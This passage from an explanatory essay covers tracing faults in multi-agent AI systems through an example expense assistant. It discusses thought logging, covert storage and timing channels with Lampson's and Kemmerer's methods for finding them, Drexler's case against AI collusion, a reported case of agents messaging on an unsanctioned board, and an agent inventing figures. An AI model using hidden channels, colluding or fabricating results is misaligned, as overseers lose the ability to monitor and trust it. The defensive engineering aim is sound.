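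The higher scores also do not mean that models can now find causes, because TRAIL rewards a judge for finding any error, including a formatting slip that didn't affect the result. Zhang and colleagues asked for the error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is much closer to what an engineer needs to know.

### Faults that no single step contains

Some failures are visible only across several steps. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types. Madvil and colleagues report that these types are based on 200 traces, and Deshpande and colleagues say the paper focuses on reasoning and coordination between agents.

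In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent had to find two airflow figures from a YouTube video. It searched badly, repeated a failing call, found no figures and then made them up. Judging each step alone caught the malformed call and the made-up figures but missed the poor search and the repeated errors. Judging the whole run caught everything except the malformed call. In the trace they print, the judge gave the invented final answer only 2 out of 5, but its written explanation described the figures as correct. The answer had the required format, and the step alone did not show that the agent had never found a source.

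Feedback loops are harder to find because every step in them may be correct. Suppose one component resets the company's hotel limit each month to 10 per cent above the average approved bill. Another component books the hotels and tends to choose rooms that cost a share s of the limit. If the company approves all the bills, then

next limit = 1.1 × s × current limit

If the booking component spends the full limit, s is 1 and the limit rises from 180 euros to 386 in eight months. If it spends 85 per cent of the limit, the multiplier is 0.935 and the limit falls to 105 euros in the same time. Whether the limit rises or falls depends on the behaviour of both components. The record of any single booking looks normal, so an observer has to compare the limit across months to see the change. Someone who knew both rules could have predicted the rise before the first booking, just as they could have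 predicted the refusals from the equations for cents and euros.

Components can also repeat an error to one another until it looks well supported. For example, the receipt reader may misread 3 March as 8 March. The planner copies the wrong date into a note, and the message writer puts it in an email to the employee. When a later claim for the same trip arrives, the planner finds the email and treats it as confirmation. Three records now give the same date, but source labels would show that all three came from one photograph, so an investigator should count independent sources rather than records.

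Two components that read the photograph separately may still make the same error if they use the same general model. If each misreads 5 per cent of dates, both could be wrong on up to 5 per cent of receipts, compared with 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent.

### Recording what a system believes and wants

A call record shows what a component did but not what it was trying to achieve. Chalmers proposes what he calls a thought log, which would list an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. These are attitudes towards statements about the world, such as believing that a hotel is expensive or wanting a claim to succeed. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows a sense of these terms broad enough that even a thermostat has a goal.

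Chalmers gives the example of a chess program. The log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A call record would contain only the move. He would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, which he calls reason logging, and to the internal mechanism that produced it.

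A thought log would make the hotel fault obvious. The call record contains the number 12,000, which looks acceptable to anyone who expects cents, but the checker's thought log would show that the checker treated it as 12,000 euros.

Chalmers discusses two principles for deciding what an internal state represents, and they also help explain this disagreement over the message. One is based on what the state carries information about, and the other on what it leads the system to do. The message 12,000 means 120 euros under the first principle, because the reader sends it when a bill is for 120 euros. It means 12,000 euros under the second, because the checker treats the bill as that large. A channel has one clear meaning only if both principles give the same answer, and engineers can test this by sending known receipts through the reader and the checker together.

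No existing method can produce a full thought log, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. One approach, similar to Drexler's extraction networks, trains a probe to detect whether a model represents a particular statement as true. This has worked for the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. But researchers usually need a separate probe for each statement, and to train it they have to know when the statement is true. Probes detect something like beliefs, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.

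Sparse autoencoders, which re-encode a model's internal state as a small set of active features, don't need a list of statements in advance. Anthropic used one with 34 million possible features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of the features seemed to have a recognisable meaning. These features mostly correspond to concepts rather than complete statements. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model's written reasoning contains complete statements, but it can be false or leave out important attitudes.

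Thought logging also depends on the kind of progress in interpretability that Drexler did not want safety to require. If it worked, it would be a good complement to a call record when a component acts on a false belief or an unwanted goal. It would help much less with the rising hotel limit, because neither component has a false belief or aims for higher spending. The component that sets the limit correctly believes that the average bill has gone up, and the booking component correctly believes that its hotels are within the limit.

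## Communication outside the defined channels

All the methods described so far assume that the engineers' list of channels is complete. Source labels can show that no calendar data reached the policy checker only if the graph includes every route into the checker. The category field limits the planner to 4 bits per claim only if the planner can't reach the checker some other way. If both can open the same folder, the planner can pass the checker as much data as the folder can hold.

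Lists of a system's communication channels are normally incomplete. In *A practical approach to identifying storage and timing channels*, Richard Kemmerer (2002) looked back on twenty years of work on secure computers and observed that, in practice, users can communicate outside the intended channels.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he calls a service, on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from passing that data to anyone except the customer. Lampson pointed out that a service that works badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, while a leak usually leaves none. Employees will complain if an expense assistant refuses their hotel bills for a week, but it could spread calendar entries among its components for years while still settling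 claims correctly.

Lampson lists seven possible leaks and sorts the routes into three kinds. One kind, legitimate channels, is meant to carry information but can carry more than the designers intended. In his example, the amount on the service's bill could encode some of the customer's data. In the expense assistant, the wording of the note and the choice of calls are legitimate channels.

Storage channels use anything that one program can change and another can read. This includes shared files, but Lampson also counts the lock that stops two programs from using a file at the same time. Even a program that can only check whether the file is in use learns something about the other program.

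He reserves the term "covert channels" for those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the computer's speed. Other programs also affect the speed, so this channel is noisy. But information theory shows that suitable coding can get a message through reliably, however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero. The rate may be very low. (Later writers, including Kemmerer, also call storage channels covert.)

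An account on the Multicians website, which records the history of the early operating system Multics, gives a simple test for such channels. If anything one process does changes any result another process gets, there is a channel between them.

### How an AI system gains unlisted routes

Most unlisted routes begin as conveniences. The company might let the expense assistant save notes about each employee so that it doesn't ask the same question twice. Every component that can open those notes can then read what the others wrote. A shared folder for receipts has the same effect, and even a file's name or size can carry information.

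A cache, which stores recent results for reuse, is a less obvious channel. If the currency converter keeps the rates it has looked up, it answers faster for a date it has seen before. A component that can time the reply may be able to tell that someone else recently filed a claim for that date.

Web access creates a much larger gap. Two components that can read and write on the same public website have shared storage outside the company, which an inventory of the company's own files won't include.

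People also carry information between components. A clerk may paste an email from the message writer into the typed line of a new claim. The text will then be labeled "typed line", although a neural network wrote it.

One general model may fill several roles, such as planner and policy checker, in separate conversations that exchange no messages. But if the company later trains the model on its stored conversations, details from the planner's work can reach the checker through the weights. The roles may also compete for the same computing capacity, so the checker slows down when the planner is busy.

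None of these routes requires a component to hide anything. An out-of-date note can mislead the planner just as a deliberate message could.

### A matrix for the expense assistant

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a systematic way to look for communication routes outside the defined channels. Engineers draw a table with a row for every property of every shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and a column for every operation the system can perform. They write R where an operation reads the property or depends on it in any way, and M where the operation modifies it.

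Suppose the policy checker keeps a list of doubtful claims for the company's auditors, and the planner should not see it. The message writer uses the list to decide whether to ask for an original receipt. The planner reads earlier emails to the employee before handling a new claim. All three components share a daily limit on calls to the general model. To keep the matrix small, each column here covers everything one component does outside its defined channels.

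| Shared resource | Planner | Policy checker | Message writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of doubtful claims | | R, M | R |
| Emails to employees | R | | M |
| Remaining model allowance | R, M | R, M | R, M |
| Company rules | | R | |

Next, the engineers add indirect reads. For each R in a component's column, they find the components with an M in the same row and copy those components' other R marks into that column. For example, the message writer reads the list of doubtful claims and modifies the emails, which the planner reads, so the planner gets an R for the list. If the assistant asks one employee for original receipts and not another, the emails reveal to the planner whose claims looked doubtful. The engineers repeat this step until no marks change.

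When the matrix includes the shared allowance, every cell gets an R, because each component both reads and changes the allowance. This is correct but too broad to be useful. If the company gives each component its own allowance, only three indirect reads remain. The planner depends on the list of doubtful claims and the company rules, and the message writer depends on the rules.

A row can carry information only if it has both an R and an M, so the engineers can ignore the company rules as a route. For the other rows, Kemmerer gives four possible verdicts:

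- The two components already have a permitted channel, so this one makes no difference.
- The reader learns nothing useful.
- The sender and the reader are the same component.
- The route is a potential channel.

The policy checker's own list carries information from Monday's claims to Tuesday's. The third verdict classes the checker's access to this list as harmless, which is too lenient if the company wants the checker to judge each claim independently of earlier ones. In that case, the engineers should treat the checker on Monday and the checker on Tuesday as two components.

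A potential storage channel requires a sender that can change a property and a receiver that can detect the change. The two also need some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. Kemmerer admits that judging this last condition takes imagination and insight into the system. A timing channel also requires a clock and a sender that can affect how long the receiver waits.

The engineers then estimate each channel's capacity and decide whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. For a timing channel, Kemmerer's calculation amounts to

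bits per second = n / (T + 2ⁿ t)

where n is the number of bits sent at once, T is the fixed time for each exchange and t is the smallest difference in time that the receiver can detect. Sending more bits at once helps at first, but each extra bit doubles the delay required. With T at a thousandth of a second and t at a millionth, the rate peaks at 6,369 bits per second when n is 8. The policy checker takes about four seconds per claim. If an observer could distinguish its replies only to the nearest second, the same formula gives about a quarter of a bit per second.

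Kemmerer's team applied the matrix to the design of a secure network computer and found a number of channels. Their typical capacity was 20 bits per second and the worst had 5,000, although noise would make the real rates much lower. The designers then changed the system to block or narrow them. Even 20 bits per second adds up to 576,000 bits in an eight-hour day, enough to fill more than 400 of the assistant's free-text notes.

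The matrix can't show that the list of rows is complete. Kemmerer says the method increases assurance but doesn't guarantee that engineers have found every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could guarantee this for a moderately complex system. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, says the method works for storage channels but not timing channels. Kemmerer did find a timing channel with it, but only after adding the system clock and an operation for giving up the processor, so someone has to suspect that timing matters before the matrix can help.

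Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both the matrix and a version of noninterference to the design of a real secure computer and found that they had different strengths and weaknesses. Both methods start from a description of the system, so neither will reveal a folder that the description leaves out.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Unlisted routes matter more if components cooperate to use them. In section 20 of his report, Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent such cooperation. He imagines a group of highly capable systems that answer questions and criticise one another's answers. None of them is trustworthy alone, and the danger is that they will all support the same deception.

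His argument relies on the fact that a single honest critic can expose a false answer. Suppose each of n critics would join a deception with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that all of them join is

qⁿ

If q is 0.9, this is 35 per cent for ten critics and 0.5 per cent for fifty. Drexler would also give the systems different histories, information and objectives, so that they have less reason to join together. He would apply a fixed model to each problem with no memory of earlier ones, so that it can't reward past cooperation or punish betrayal. He adds that developers have practical reasons to make these choices anyway, since varied proposals and critics improve the answers.

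Superintelligent systems might be able to collude without communicating, because each could infer that the others existed and reason its way to the same plan. Drexler considers this worst case in a footnote and answers that systems so good at inference would also realise that some of the others had different knowledge and opposing roles, and would therefore see collusion as risky or infeasible. This answer is reasonable if the differences are real, but not very reassuring if the systems acting as critics are all copies of each other.

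The 2019 argument also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives, which Drexler thinks follows from the nature of digital systems. His revised version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adds limited communication to the conditions that disrupt collusion and recommends a sparse, carefully designed network of channels. This is an improvement, but developers must still make sure that the system has no other routes for communication.

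People who rely on defined channels can't assume that AI systems will communicate only through them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Drexler argues that large numbers make complete collusion harder, but they evidently don't prevent communication.

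Many current systems also fail his other conditions, because one general model fills several roles. The table compares an expense assistant of this kind with his conditions.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Expense assistant with one general model |
|---|---|
| Many components, all of which must take part | The planner and the policy checker may be enough |
| Different histories and objectives | The same training, with different instructions |
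| Limited communication | Defined channels, plus any shared notes, emails and allowance |
| Single decisions without memory | Met only if the company resets every component and keeps no notes |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Each copy may be able to predict how another would respond |

The calculation for fifty critics doesn't hold when the critics are copies of one another. If one copy joins a deception because of something in its training, the others probably will too. If their behaviour matches perfectly, the probability that all fifty join is 90 per cent, the same as for one.

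Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so they can also look as if they are colluding when they aren't. If the planner and the policy checker both get a claim wrong, an investigator may suspect that one sent the other a hidden message, even though no route exists between them.

The company can restore some of Drexler's conditions by using another supplier's model as the policy checker and resetting it before each claim. The two models will still have learned from much of the same public text, so their mistakes won't be fully independent. Fixed software that compares the amount with the company's limit would add a check that doesn't share the models' training.

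### What engineers can check

Engineers can sort the routes they know about by the evidence they have for each. Some routes are physically absent, some leave a record, and engineers only assume that the others are unused.

| Possible route | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checker to the web | Absent | Its machine has no outside connection |
| Message writer to planner through old emails | Recorded | The file system logs every read and write |
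| Planner to policy checker through later training | Assumed unused | The supplier promises not to train on the conversations |
| Message writer to planner through a clerk | Assumed unused | Staff have instructions not to paste emails into claims |
| Policy checker to planner through response times | Assumed unused | None |

Engineers should list a prompt instruction not to use the web as an assumption, because the component can still connect. Blocking the connection is better, but they should test the block from the component's own machine, and again after each change to the system. They must also check what the machine can reach indirectly. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, if a confined program calls another program, the second must be either trustworthy or under the same confinement. For example, blocking a policy checker's web access does little if the checker can use an unrestricted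 search tool to fetch pages.

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, and it would be impractical for the planner, which has to call other components. The rule suits the policy checker better, because the checker can receive a form and return a verdict while calling only its model.

The company can mask the routes it can't remove. Masking, which Lampson proposed, lets the caller determine what the confined program puts into a route. For example, the software that carries the calls could hold every verdict until ten seconds after the request. If the checker always finishes within that time, the delay reveals nothing about the claim, but a typical verdict would arrive six seconds later. Releasing verdicts after either five or ten seconds would shorten the typical wait and limit the timing channel to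 one bit per claim.

Engineers can look for routes missing from the list by putting an invented word into one source and searching every component's inputs for it. If a made-up restaurant name from a test calendar appears in the policy checker's input on a claim without a calendar label, the graph is missing an arrow. If the name doesn't appear, a route may still exist, because a component could have rephrased the entry or passed on only a yes or no.

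When engineers use the graph to argue that a component lacks some information, they can leave out routes that are physically absent. They should draw an arrow for every recorded route, even one with no logged traffic so far, because a later claim may use it. They should also draw an arrow for any route they only assume is unused. If that arrow brings the calendar label to the policy checker, the engineers can say only that the checker has no calendar information as long as the clerk follows instructions and the supplier keeps its promise.
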